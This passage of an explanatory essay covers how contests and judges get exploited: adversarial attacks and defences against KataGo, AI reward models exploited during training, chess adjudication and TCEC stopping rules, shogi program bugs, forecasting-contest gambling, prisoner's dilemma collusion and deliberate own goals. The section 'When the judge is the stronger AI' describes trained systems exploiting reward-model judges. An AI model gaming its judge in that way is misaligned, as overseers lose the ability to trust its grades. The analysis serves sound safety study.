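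In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. They argue that Go should favour the defender because the programs are far above human level, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the point of the game is to withstand an opponent. Four of the five researchers had worked on the original attack. Each defence worked against the attacks it was built for. The table shows how newly trained attackers performed.

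| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, final attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
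| Different network design | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The first three rows concern Wu's practice positions. Wu added positions from the gift attack and the 65% attack to KataGo's training. The researchers then trained the attacker with the larger ring, and it beat the May 2024 network, the newest version they tested, more often than not.

For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo against an attacker, trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The resulting KataGo could beat every attacker from the earlier rounds, but its results against new ones depended heavily on search. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. It had used less than 5% as much computing power as the defender. The attacker from the final round did much better against deeper search, but took 26% as much computing power as the defender. Scientific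 American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* reported the 91%, 81% and 78% figures without the search settings, which makes the first two defences look weaker than they were.

The third defence tested whether KataGo's weakness comes from its convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn to judge a group's safety from local features, and that this would fail on a large ring. The researchers therefore trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached roughly the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals. But it lost 78% of its games to a retrained cyclic attacker, so convolution cannot be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play. A program that practises only against itself may rarely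 encounter a ring under attack, because neither side has learned to attack one.

The different versions of the cyclic attack look much alike to human players, who can stop them all equally easily. Someone who learns to watch for one ring will watch for others. KataGo learned to handle the rings it saw in training, but changing the ring's size or the stones inside it was enough to make it repeat the mistake.

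The gift attack, by contrast, depends on the superko rule, which forbids moves that restore an earlier position of the whole board. The attacker sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but superko forbids the move. One of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life, and KataGo loses heavily. The recapture would be legal if superko also took account of whose turn it was, because the other player would now be to move. This attack is therefore closest to the corner weakness, where a clause leads the stronger side into a real mistake. KataGo makes the mistake even though its network receives a list of the moves that superko forbids.

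Pelrine also repeated this attack by hand. According to the game notes in *Adversarial policies in Go*, some attempts failed because Pelrine was too far behind for the gift to make up the difference. Like the pass attack, this attack works less well when KataGo searches more.

In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them. Tseng and colleagues think that a Go program might become secure if researchers could efficiently find enough different attacks and train it against all of them. Until then, strong Go programs seem to be, as Wu described them to Scientific American, superhuman on average but not in the worst cases.

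### When the judge is the stronger AI

The Go results suggest that an AI judge may not be safe even if it is more capable than the system it grades. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind much of the Go research, discusses what happens if the judging AI is in KataGo's position and the system being trained is in the attacker's.

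Developers often train an AI system to earn high grades from a reward model, a second AI that has learned to imitate human ratings. Training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the grade, just as the attacker's training strengthened whatever beat KataGo. The system can exploit the reward model without understanding it, intending to deceive it, or being very capable. According to the essay, attackers that started from random play were winning decisively after as little as 0.3% of KataGo's training time, or 6% once KataGo had the passing restriction.

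The comparison is imperfect, because KataGo was frozen while the attacker trained. Developers can keep updating a judge, and people can correct it when they notice a bad answer with a good grade. If people can always recognise a bad answer, fixing an exploitable judge may take little more than extra human ratings. According to the essay, this helps, but reward models still give high grades to gibberish even after repeated updates. Developers therefore also penalise the system being trained for drifting too far from the way it wrote before. People also cannot correct grades for work they cannot assess, which is the work they would most want an AI to judge.

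The risk also depends on how developers use the judge. By the essay's subjective estimate, it is high when a system trains on the judge's grades and low to medium when the judge only inspects the system, since inspection doesn't directly train the system to pass. But a developer whose expensive new system fails an inspection will probably adjust it and try again, and each attempt is another chance to exploit a weakness in the judge. A Go player on the research team needed only a few games of trial and error to adapt the cyclic attack to Leela Zero.

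Another option is to give the judge more time for each decision, as search does for KataGo. The essay compares search with proposals to strengthen an AI judge by letting it consult copies of itself. In Go, 32 visits were enough to stop the pass attack, while the cyclic attack still won most games at 10 million visits. A developer could not have predicted that difference from KataGo's record against ordinary opponents, which was excellent in both cases.

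## Games decided by referees, clocks and illegal moves

KataGo and its attackers played their games to the end, but many games stop early. Sometimes the hall closes, or a tournament program stops the game to save time, and someone has to decide the result from the unfinished position. Chess players call this adjudication. Other games end because a clock runs out or a player breaks a rule.

### Unfinished games in English chess leagues

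English chess leagues play on weekday evenings. Foley's *Calling time on adjournments* traces the custom to the suburban railways of the late nineteenth century. Commuters who went home first could not start until about 7.30pm, and they had to stop after two and a half or three hours. They could adjourn an unfinished game and resume it on another day, or send the position to an adjudicator, usually a strong player and nowadays one helped by a chess engine. Under the Surrey league rules that Foley quotes, a game goes to adjudication if neither player chooses another way of finishing it.

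According to *Frequently Asked Questions About Adjudication* from CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, an adjudicator's decision should reflect best play by both sides, regardless of the players' actual strength. Ideally, the adjudicator does not know the players' names or ratings.

This helps the weaker player. Under the Elo formula, a player facing an opponent rated 400 points higher can expect to score 0.09 points over a whole game, and perhaps somewhat more from a level position halfway through. An adjudicator would award half a point for that level position. A weaker player with a winning position also benefits, because the adjudicator awards the win without requiring the player to find the remaining moves.

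Players adapted to this. In a comment on Foley's article, Alastair Scott recalls playing in the London Commercial League in the early 1990s, when sessions ran from about 7pm to 9.30pm. Opponents often got a favourable position and then stalled until the session ended, hoping for a good verdict. Scott had come from Scotland, where players finished their games on the night, and thought the practice unfair.

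According to CCLA, an adjudicator who cannot prove who is winning will usually award a win for extra material but not for better-placed pieces alone. CCLA therefore warns players to be careful about sacrificing material in games that may be adjudicated. This rule of thumb is least reliable in blocked positions. *Uckfield 1 v Argumentatives*, a report on a Sussex league match from the 2018–19 season, describes an unfinished game in which one player had won a rook for a lesser piece but the position was very closed. Counting material would favour that player, but the correct result would be a draw if the other side had a fortress.

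Players can contest a verdict. The Sussex County Chess Association charges £5 to submit a position and £10 to appeal, and refunds the fee if the claim succeeds. A player who appeals must supply detailed analysis and send a copy to the opposing captain, who has seven days to reply, so that the adjudicator has arguments from both sides to check.

Adjournment avoids the verdict but creates other incentives. Both players can go home and consult an engine. In the Thames Valley league, a player who insists on continuing must travel to the opponent's club unless the players agree otherwise. Foley points out that a player with the better position may accept a draw to avoid a second trip.

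In 2014, Alex Holowczak, the English Chess Federation's director of home chess, proposed that the federation stop grading competitions that allowed adjudication, arguing that FIDE's laws do not recognise it as a valid way to complete a game (Holowczak, 2014, *ECF Adjudication Proposal*). Members rejected the proposal by 138 votes to 85 (English Chess Federation, 2015, *ECF AGM minutes 2014*). Its supporters called adjudication unpopular and "not chess" in substance, while opponents thought adjudication too rare to be worth the trouble and feared that players who liked it would give up chess. Foley prefers digital clocks that add a few seconds after every move, because organisers can then choose a time limit that lets almost every game finish before closing time.

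### How computer tournaments stop games early

The Top Chess Engine Championship, or TCEC, plays its games one at a time around the clock, so a long drawn endgame delays every later game. Its organisers use the engines' own evaluations to end games early. Under older rules that TCEC published around Season 14, a game was a draw from move 35 onwards if both engines had kept their evaluations within 0.08 pawns of zero for five moves. Any capture or pawn move restarted the count. If both engines gave the same side an advantage of at least 10 pawns for five moves, that side won.

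The organisers later widened the drawing range to 0.15 pawns. They also abolished the win rule in Season 20, as *The 20th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC20* reports. In the Season 25 final between the two top engines, the draw rule still ended 45% of games, while only 27% ended in checkmate, according to *Season 25 superfinal statistics* (2023).

An English adjudicator tries to work out the result of perfect play, while TCEC's draw rule is based on a prediction of how the two engines playing would finish the game. Critics and defenders of the rule often disagree about which of these results it should be based on.

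MikeGL (2021) complained in *TCEC* about a game between Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish in the Season 20 final. The game ended on move 44 because, over the last ten half-moves, Leela's evaluations were 0.13, 0.13, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.14, and Stockfish's were all 0.00. The position still had queens, rooks and knights, and it had not yet occurred three times. Under the older limit of 0.08, the game would have continued.

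Another poster in that discussion, Uri Blass, called it unfair to let the players' evaluations decide the result, since a player can still make a mistake and lose from a position that both rate at zero. A third, Alayan, replied that if both top engines rate a position as almost equal, neither has a realistic chance of beating the other. Alayan thought wrong decisions were very rare but gave no figures. Organisers could measure the error rate by letting a random sample of these games continue.

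The rule offers some protection against manipulation, because an engine cannot claim a draw just by reporting 0.00. Its opponent's evaluation must also be near zero. But either engine can prevent this kind of draw by reporting a larger number. In a 2017 game between the engines Gull and Fire, Gull kept reporting a small edge for itself in a drawn rook ending, and the game lasted until move 104.

### A tablebase win in a drawn position

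TCEC also uses tablebases to stop games. These databases give the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left. In November 2016, a tablebase result gave Stockfish a win over Houdini that neither engine's evaluation had predicted.

*Season 9 superfinal, games 17-20* (2016) describes a game between Stockfish and Houdini in which Stockfish had a queen against two bishops and both engines had evaluated the position at zero for ten moves. The program running the match then declared Stockfish the winner because its tablebase, which did not account for the fifty-move rule, showed a forced mate in 72 moves. The engines were using a different tablebase that did account for the rule. With no pawns on the board, only a capture could restart the count, and Houdini could avoid a capture for more than fifty moves.

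In chess, a cursed win is a forced mate that the fifty-move rule turns into a draw. In the forum thread *Cursed win at TCEC* (2016), one poster used the engines' tablebase to play the position out and reached a draw after fifty more moves by each side. Another poster, Norm Pollock, argued that the stopping rule had failed in its only purpose, which was to save time by giving the result the engines would have reached anyway.

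The organiser let the win stand because the published rules provided for automatic tablebase decisions, and earlier games had ended the same way. Some fans also thought that a forced mate should count however long it takes. But both engines had chosen their moves as if the fifty-move rule applied. If Houdini had used the referee's tablebase, it might have avoided this ending and found another way to draw.

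Stockfish won the match 54½–45½, according to *TCEC Season 9 Superfinal Week 4* (2016). It would have won 54–46 if the disputed game had been a draw.

H. G. Muller, a chess programmer, suggested in *Cursed win at TCEC* that the referee should make the engines move almost instantly once they reach a tablebase position. This would also save time, but the engines would still have to achieve the result on the board. Muller accepted that it would be fair only if both engines had tablebases. Another poster worried that organisers would sometimes set the time limit wrongly and ruin a game that was almost over.

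### When the judge has the same blind spot

Requiring two engines to agree does not help if both make the same mistake. In the fortress puzzle described earlier, Stockfish and Leela both evaluate a drawn position as winning for White. If both put White's advantage above 10 pawns, TCEC's old win rule would have awarded White the game after five moves. Without that rule, White has to make progress to win, and the game eventually ends in a draw.

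A more serious example comes from Go, where KataGo usually evaluated its position as winning during the cyclic attack until shortly before the decisive capture. If a tournament had stopped each game once two copies of KataGo agreed on who was ahead, it would have recorded many of KataGo's losses as wins. Nobody looking at the results would have found the weakness, because the games would have ended before the attacker could expose it.

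A second judge therefore adds little if it learned from the same games in the same way. Playing the game out gives better evidence, but only if one of the players knows how to exploit the mistake, since two copies of KataGo might both overlook the capture.

### Tsukada against Puella Alpha, 2013

In shogi, most pieces attack mainly forwards, so a king that reaches the far side of the board is hard to checkmate. If both kings get there, the players may have no realistic way to finish the game. Professionals call this an impasse and count their pieces, including captured ones. A rook or bishop is worth five points and every other piece except the king is worth one, whether or not it has promoted.

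| Pieces | Number in the set | Points each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooks and bishops | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Other pieces, except kings | 34 | 1 | 34 |
| Kings | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All pieces | 40 | | 54 |

Under the professional rule, a player with fewer than 24 points loses. If both have at least 24, neither wins. Impasses are rare. *将棋AIの進化が公式戦の戦型選択に与えた影響*, a Japanese study of how AI affected professional openings, lists six in the year to March 2012, compared with 2,379 games with a winner.

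On 13 April 2013, the professional Yasuaki Tsukada played the program Puella Alpha, runner-up in the previous year's computer championship, in one game of a five-game match between professionals and computers. Computers won three of the other four games. Tsukada was losing on the board but got his king to safety on the far side, and Puella Alpha's king also crossed to the opposite side.

Tsukada was still well short of 24 points, so he had to win material. A player with no rook or bishop needs 24 of the 34 smaller pieces. Capturing one rook or bishop reduces that number to 19, and capturing two reduces it to 14. Puella Alpha spent moves promoting pawns, which normally makes them more dangerous but added nothing to its score. Tsukada gradually won enough pieces, and the game ended in a draw after 230 moves. Since the two scores always total 54, each player must have finished with between 24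 and 30.

The choice of threshold matters because many amateur events use a 27-point rule, under which a player with 24, 25 or 26 points would lose. Tsukada still had to play well to reach the professional threshold for a draw. The rule gave him a goal he could achieve after checkmate was out of reach, and Puella Alpha was poor at preventing it.

### Nagase against Selene, 2015

On 21 March 2015, another professional, Takuya Nagase, beat the program Selene with a move it did not recognise as legal. Shogi pieces can usually promote when they move into, within or out of the far three rows. A promoted bishop keeps all its old moves and gains new ones, so players almost always promote it, but they are allowed not to.

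Shogi players occasionally have a reason to leave a bishop unpromoted. A player may not give checkmate by dropping a captured pawn onto the board. If a promoted bishop would cover the king's last escape square, the pawn drop would be checkmate and therefore illegal. Leaving the bishop unpromoted gives the king an escape and makes the drop legal. *ルール通りに動くゲームAIの作成*, a Kindai University lecture on programming games, shows Koji Tanigawa using this idea in a 1983 professional game and warns that programmers easily forget to include such moves.

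Nagase captured a pawn with his bishop, giving check, but did not promote the bishop. Selene failed to process the move and placed a silver general, leaving its king in check. That is illegal in shogi, so Selene forfeited.

Nagase said after the game that he had already been winning. He had discovered the bug while practising against Selene, and had worked out a win before he used it. A promoted bishop on the same square would also have given check, so he did not need the unusual move to continue his attack, but the bug ended the game sooner.

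A much weaker player who knew about the bug might still have made Selene forfeit, even from a lost position, by giving check with an unpromoted bishop. Selene's ordinary results would barely have revealed the bug, because opponents have so little reason to leave a bishop unpromoted. Its developer needed to add the missing moves to the program's list of legal moves, because changing the forfeit rule would not have fixed the program.

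### The Pistons and the 24-second clock

Basketball in 1950 had a game clock but no limit on how long a team could keep the ball. On 22 November, the Fort Wayne Pistons visited the Minneapolis Lakers, the reigning champions. The Lakers had George Mikan, the dominant player of the period, and rarely lost at home. The Pistons decided to hold the ball as long as they could and shoot only occasionally.

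The Pistons beat the Lakers 19–18, still the lowest-scoring game in NBA history. Each team made only four baskets from open play and scored the rest of its points from free throws. Mikan scored 15 of the Lakers' 18 points. The Pistons outscored the Lakers 3–1 in the final quarter.

Holding the ball reduced the number of attacks, which gave luck more influence over the result even though the Pistons were no better at scoring. Suppose the stronger team scores one point on 50% of its attacks and the weaker team on 40%. The weaker team wins about 7% of games if each team gets 100 attacks, but about 25% if each gets ten, with another 16% tied.

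In 1954, the NBA gave teams 24 seconds to shoot. Danny Biasone, who owned the Syracuse Nationals, had estimated that an enjoyable game contained about 120 shots, and dividing the 2,880 seconds in a 48-minute game by 120 gives 24. Average scoring rose from about 79 points per team to 93 in the first season with the clock. A team could still play slowly, but if it held the ball as long as the Pistons had, it would now lose possession.

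### The LG Cup final, 2025

In January 2025, Ke Jie of China played Byun Sang-il of South Korea in the final of the LG Cup, a major international Go tournament. Both were among the best players in the world. Ke won the first of the three games, then lost the second because of where he put his captured stones.

Korean scoring counts captured stones, so each player needs to see how many the opponent has taken. The Korea Baduk Association, which governs Go in South Korea, had recently begun requiring players to keep captured stones in the lid of their bowl. A first breach brought a warning and a two-point penalty, and a second lost the game. Chinese players have less reason to care where they put captured stones, because Chinese scoring does not count them. Ke broke the rule twice in the second game and forfeited.

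In the third game, the referee penalised Ke two points for another breach. Ke refused to continue, objecting that the referee had interrupted play at a moment that helped Byun. The organisers awarded Byun the game and the title. The Chinese Go association did not accept the result. In February, the Korean association abolished forfeits for accumulated warnings and stopped deducting points for misplaced captured stones.

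The penalty was too large. Two points can easily decide a game between players this evenly matched, and a forfeit always does. Byun needed to be able to count the stones, and the referee could have ensured that by telling Ke to put them back in the lid. Neither player had used the rule as a strategy, and its wording had no gap.

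## Tournament and forecasting scores that reward the weaker entrant

The LG Cup penalties decided individual games. In other contests every individual result is fair, but the way organisers combine the results can reward the weaker entrant. Forecasting contests are a good example because there is a sound formula for grading a single forecast.

### Grading one forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow. The Brier score counts rain as 1 and no rain as 0, and squares the difference between the outcome and the forecast. The forecaster's penalty is 0.4², or 0.16, if it rains, and 0.6², or 0.36, if it stays dry. Some versions double this number or reverse its sign, which doesn't affect who does better.

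If the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right, p(1 − p), is the same for every forecaster. The second is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. Forecasters who want the lowest expected penalty should therefore say what they believe. A formula with this property is a proper scoring rule.

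Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening. A good forecaster says 0.6 and a reckless one says 1. Their expected penalties are 0.24 and 0.40, so the good forecaster does better on average. But the reckless forecaster has the lower penalty whenever the event happens, so a prize for the lowest penalty would go to the worse forecaster 60% of the time.

Scoring more events makes the reckless forecaster less likely to win. With two independent events, each with a 60% chance, the reckless forecaster wins only if both happen, which is 36% of the time. If just one happens, the reckless forecaster's total penalty is 1 and the good forecaster's is 0.52. With ten such events, the reckless forecaster wins only if at least nine happen, which is about 5% of the time.

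### Adding more reckless entrants

Reckless entrants are more likely to beat the good forecaster if they make different guesses from one another. If they all said 1 to everything, they would all get the same score, so a hundred of them would be no more likely to produce a winner than one. Suppose instead that in the ten-event contest, each reckless entrant tosses a coin for each event and says either 0 or 1. Each has an expected total penalty of 5, compared with 2.4 for the good forecaster.

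| Coin-tossers in the contest | Chance that at least one beats the good forecaster |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 38% |
| 100 | 94% |

The good forecaster's penalty is usually between 2 and 3, so a coin-tosser typically needs eight correct guesses out of ten to beat that. Few manage it, but in a group of 100 somebody almost always does. One person could get the same result by entering under 100 names, and a developer could do so by submitting many versions of an AI model to a leaderboard with a short enough test.

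Better-informed contestants also have a reason to gamble. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters, one who thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening and one who thinks it has a 90% chance. If both report what they believe, the first wins only if the event does not happen, and so expects a 20% chance of winning. If the first instead reports a number above 90%, that forecaster wins whenever the event happens, and so expects an 80% chance of winning.

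Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, runs one each year to predict games in the American college basketball championship. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, explained afterwards that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions. He then looked for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five, which is not necessarily the most accurate one.

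A contestant who is already ahead may instead make more cautious forecasts. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes a contest that the mathematics department at York held during the 2010 football World Cup. MacKay was leading with a few matches left and switched to more cautious forecasts, which turned out to be almost the same as the bookmakers' odds. The head of department, in second place, had been submitting those odds all along. Similar forecasts get similar scores, so the switch protected MacKay's lead.

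MacKay won by an average of 0.002 per match. Under MacKay's own rule of thumb, the winner of a contest that size is almost certainly the best forecaster only if the margin is above 0.02, so luck probably contributed to this win. MacKay recommends collecting every forecast before the first match so that nobody can adjust theirs to the standings, but entrants can still exaggerate from the start, as Landgraf's method shows.

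The department later switched to the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. This is also a proper scoring rule, and a forecaster who gave the actual result no chance scores minus infinity. Some players still put all their probability on one result towards the end of the tournament and finished with a score of minus infinity. The penalty doesn't deter players who care only about finishing first, because to them second place is no better than last.

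### When nobody gambles

A weaker entrant can also win an honest contest. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated contests with 300 entrants and 100 questions, whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. Each entrant had a fixed error size and, on each question, gave a probability that was too high or too low by that amount, at random. These errors were spread evenly from zero for the best entrant to 30 percentage points for the worst.

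The scores worked well in one-on-one comparisons, where an entrant with no error beat one with a 10-point error 87% of the time. But when all 300 competed, the very best forecasters never won, and the most likely winner was around the 100th most accurate, with a typical error of about 10 points.

This happens because the best forecasters give nearly the same probabilities and get nearly the same score, so together they have little more chance of winning than one of them would alone. Less accurate entrants miss the true probabilities in different directions. Most score worse as a result, but a few happen to err towards what actually occurs and can outscore the best forecasters.

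A simpler case, in which every event has a 50% chance, shows the size of the effect. Over 100 questions, a perfect forecaster always says 0.5 and gets a total penalty of exactly 25. An entrant who randomly says 0.3 or 0.7 on each question has an expected penalty of 29 and beats the perfect forecaster only about 2% of the time. If 100 such entrants take part, there is an 83% chance that at least one of them beats the perfect forecaster.

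As contests get longer, coin-tossers stop winning much sooner than forecasters who make these milder errors. Over 100 events that each have a 60% chance, even 100 coin-tossers would almost never produce a winner. But by MacKay's calculation, someone whose forecasts are 10 points off on evenly balanced questions still has a 16% chance of beating a perfect forecaster over 100 questions, and 2% over 400.

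Aldous's most striking result depends on some entrants being almost perfect. When the best entrant had a typical error of 5, 10 or 15 points instead of zero, the more accurate forecasters soon became more likely to win, though less reliably than one might expect. The simulation also made each entrant's errors independent of everyone else's. Aldous points out that real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so their forecasts would not spread so evenly around the truth.

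There is also evidence that doing well in real contests takes skill. The Good Judgment Project, a large tournament on world events, called its top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters". According to research that Aldous quotes, they stayed highly accurate for two more years, over hundreds of questions. Picking a group of top scorers is less risky than trusting the single winner, because a few lucky entrants do less damage to a group's average.

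### Awarding the prize by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues tried to design a contest with one prize in which honesty is always the best strategy. They proved this is impossible without some randomness. With a fixed set of forecasters, a contest has only a finite number of possible results, but each forecaster can choose from infinitely many probabilities. Some dishonest forecasts must therefore do as well as the honest one.

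Their solution, called ELF, is a lottery in which better forecasts earn a better chance of the prize. With n entrants, each one's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

where a score is 1 minus the Brier penalty. Entrants cannot change the other scores, so they can improve their chances only by improving their own expected score, and the way to do that is to be honest. For several events, the organisers average these chances.

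In the contest between the good forecaster and the reckless one, the good forecaster has a 42% chance of winning if the event happens and an 82% chance if it doesn't, or 58% overall. If the prize went to the entrant with the lower penalty, the good forecaster's overall chance would be only 40%. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, with one event and two entrants and under some technical conditions, no other honest contest picks the better forecaster more often.

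The lottery works less well in a large field. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, no entrant's chance of winning in a field of n can exceed 2/n. In the ten-event contest with 100 coin-tossers, the good forecaster would have a chance of about 1.2%, against 1.0% for each coin-tosser. Under the ordinary rule, the good forecaster finishes first or ties for first about 6% of the time. The lottery makes honesty worthwhile, but it is even worse than the ordinary rule at finding the best forecaster. The organisers would also have to justify giving the prize to someone other than the entrant with the best score.

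A second version, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the probability that the best forecaster wins approaches 1. But a rough calculation suggests that with the same 100 coin-tossers, the good forecaster would need about 9,000 events to have an even chance of winning. I-ELF also guarantees honesty only if learning about one event would not change anyone's beliefs about another. This condition fits elections poorly, because a surprise in one region makes similar surprises elsewhere more likely.

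Organisers who can afford to pay everyone can more simply pay each forecaster in proportion to their score. MacKay warns that a bonus for passing a fixed threshold would again give forecasters a reason to gamble.

### The prisoner's dilemma contest of 2004

Entrants can also work together to distort a total score. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In the iterated version, the same two players play many rounds, typically 200, so they can respond to each other's earlier choices.

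The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the game famous with two computer tournaments in which every program played every other. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move, won both. For a 20th-anniversary tournament in 2004, the organisers invited researchers to enter more than one program each.

A team from the University of Southampton entered 112 programs. *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) explains how they worked. The programs could not communicate outside the game, so each began with a prearranged sequence of moves that identified it to the others. When an ordinary member recognised its team's leader, it cooperated for the rest of the game while the leader defected. Ordinary members always defected against outsiders.

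Over 200 rounds, leaving aside the opening signals, a leader gets 1,000 points from each helper, while an outsider gets at most 200 from the same helper. Southampton's programs formed four teams of 28, so a leader with 27 helpers would gain up to 21,600 points on an outsider without playing any better against the rest of the field.

Slany and Kienreich, in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, give the results for the league with standard rules:

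| Place | Program | Entered by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | StarSN | Southampton | 117,057 |
| 2 | StarS | Southampton | 110,611 |
| 3 | StarSL | Southampton | 110,511 |
| 4 | GRIM | Standard program | 100,611 |
| 5 | OmegaTitForTat | Slany and Kienreich | 100,604 |

They count 223 entries, but *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020) gives 233. Southampton's programs would be just over half the field by the first count and just under half by the second.

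Rogers and colleagues at Southampton measured how much the helpers contributed by running contests against 18 standard programs, with one move in ten going wrong at random. Tit-for-tat on its own came sixth. A team with one helper and a leader that used tit-for-tat against outsiders won 48% of contests. With four helpers, the team won 96%.

Slany and Kienreich object that the tournament did not measure which individual strategy was best. They say the best was OmegaTitForTat, their improved version of tit-for-tat. GRIM, which cooperates until its opponent defects once and then defects forever, finished seven points ahead of OmegaTitForTat but played almost 1% more rounds. They also argue that the Southampton teams distorted the ranking of the other entrants. With so many programs that always defected, GRIM did well because it stopped cooperating with them immediately, while OmegaTitForTat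 lost points trying to restore cooperation.

They were not neutral, since they had entered teams of their own and some programs under the name of an invented Romanian student. One of their teams had more than 10,000 helpers, of which the organisers accepted only one. They estimated that 100 more helpers would have lifted their own leader from sixth place to first, with about 196,000 points to Southampton's 137,000. This estimate supports their objection, because the extra helpers would have changed the order at the top without any change to the leaders' strategies.

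The organisers had invited multiple entries, so the winning team deserved its victory, but the tournament could not clearly show which strategy was good, as a repeat of Axelrod's search should.

In 2005, the organisers limited each institution to 20 programs and added a separate league with one entry per team. OmegaTitForTat came second in that league, 1.2% behind the winner. Slany and Kienreich at first suspected that some of the lowest-scoring programs were secretly helping the winner, because they let it exploit them. But the same programs had also let OmegaTitForTat exploit them, so Slany and Kienreich decided that their suspicion was probably wrong.

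Another proposed remedy was to hold repeated rounds and remove the lowest scorer after each one, which was supposed to eliminate self-sacrificing helpers quickly. That can work when programs never make mistakes. But when moves sometimes go wrong, ordinary programs fall into long cycles of retaliation, while the helpers recognise one another and keep cooperating. Rogers and colleagues found that helpers then finished near the top. When they removed the program with the lowest total after each round, the rule eliminated the helpers' opponents instead, and teams with at least two helpers won every contest.

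### Draws between Soviet chess players

Soviet chess players may have formed a similar team during the Cold War. Players from several countries competed in the Candidates tournament for the right to challenge the world champion, and Soviet players won all five tournaments held between 1950 and 1962. After the last one, in Curaçao, Bobby Fischer accused several Soviet players of arranging draws with each other. According to the blog post *Did the Soviets Collude Against Bobby Fischer?*, he also accused Viktor Korchnoi of losing games on purpose.

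An agreement to draw lets members of a group save their energy for opponents outside it, but does not create extra points for the group. Deliberate losses are more powerful because they move points to a chosen leader, as Southampton's helpers did.

Frequent draws do not prove an agreement, because strong, evenly matched players often draw anyway, and a player who draws too much may fall behind someone who is winning. In *Did the Soviets collude?*, Moul and Nye (2009) therefore tested the accusation statistically, using results from international qualifying tournaments and Soviet national tournaments. The national tournaments are a useful comparison because the Soviet players had no foreigners to team up against.

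Moul and Nye found that the results fit a model in which the Soviet players agreed to draw with each other, but not one in which they competed normally. They then simulated the five Candidates tournaments. Soviet players won all five in about 60% of simulations with collusion and about 25% without it. An earlier version of the study found a larger difference, with more than 75% under collusion and less than 25% without it, according to WashU's *Soviets had Cold War chess cartel* (2006).

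These percentages mean that five Soviet wins were 2.4 times as likely with collusion as without it, which is fairly weak evidence by itself. They are not the probability that the players colluded. A run of wins with a one-in-four chance is not very surprising for a country with so many of the best players. The pattern of draws is stronger evidence, but it cannot show who agreed to what or support Fischer's claim about deliberate losses.

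After 1962, FIDE replaced the Candidates tournament with a series of knockout matches. A commenter in the forum thread *Soviet Cheating in FIDE Competition* thought this had almost eliminated the problem, but gave no figures. The change removes the main benefit of an agreement. When two Soviet players meet, only one can advance, so after an easy draw they still have to settle the match in another game. A foreign player's progress depends only on their own matches. A player could still lose to a compatriot on purpose, but only if the bracket paired them.

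### Barbados against Grenada, 1994

In January 1994, Barbados deliberately scored an own goal in a Caribbean Cup football qualifier because it improved their chances of going through. *When Sports Rules Go Awry* (Kendall and Lenten, 2016) gives the standings before the match. Only the top team in the group would qualify, and goal difference (goals scored minus goals conceded) separated teams that were level on points.

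| Team | Played | Points | Goal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grenada | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| Puerto Rico | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Barbados | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Barbados had to beat Grenada by two goals. The organisers had also ruled out draws, so if the scores were level after 90 minutes, the teams would play extra time until someone scored, and that goal would count double.

Barbados led 2–0 until Grenada scored in the 83rd minute. At 2–1, Barbados were winning the match but going out of the tournament. They failed to score again, and with about three minutes left, they put the ball into their own net to make it 2–2, because a single goal in extra time would give them a two-goal win.

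The choice made sense. A team that averages 1.5 goals per match has about a 5% chance of scoring in any three minutes. If both teams scored at that rate, Barbados would have about a 32% chance of scoring first in 30 minutes of extra time.

Grenada soon realized that they could qualify by either winning or losing 3–2, so they tried to score in either goal, and Barbados spent the last minutes defending both. Neither team scored in those minutes. Barbados got the winning goal in the 94th minute, and the match ended 4–2.

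The double goal was meant to reward teams for winning close matches. It became a problem only because the table also used goal difference. If the extra-time goal had counted once, Barbados would have won 3–2 and gone out, so they would have had no reason to score an own goal. Kendall and Lenten suggest that organisers should work through close finishes like this one before adopting a new rule, perhaps with simulations. FIFA did not punish Barbados, and the organisers never used the rule again.

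Changing when matches are played can remove some of these incentives. At the 1982 World Cup, West Germany and Austria knew before their last group match that a German win by one or two goals would put both through and eliminate Algeria, who had played the day before. West Germany scored after ten minutes, and the teams barely tried to score in the remaining 80. FIFA responded by scheduling the last matches in each group at the same time. That didn't remove the incentive at the 2004 European Championship, where Denmark and Sweden knew that a 2–2 draw would put both through whatever happened in Italy's match. They drew 2–2, and both denied any arrangement.

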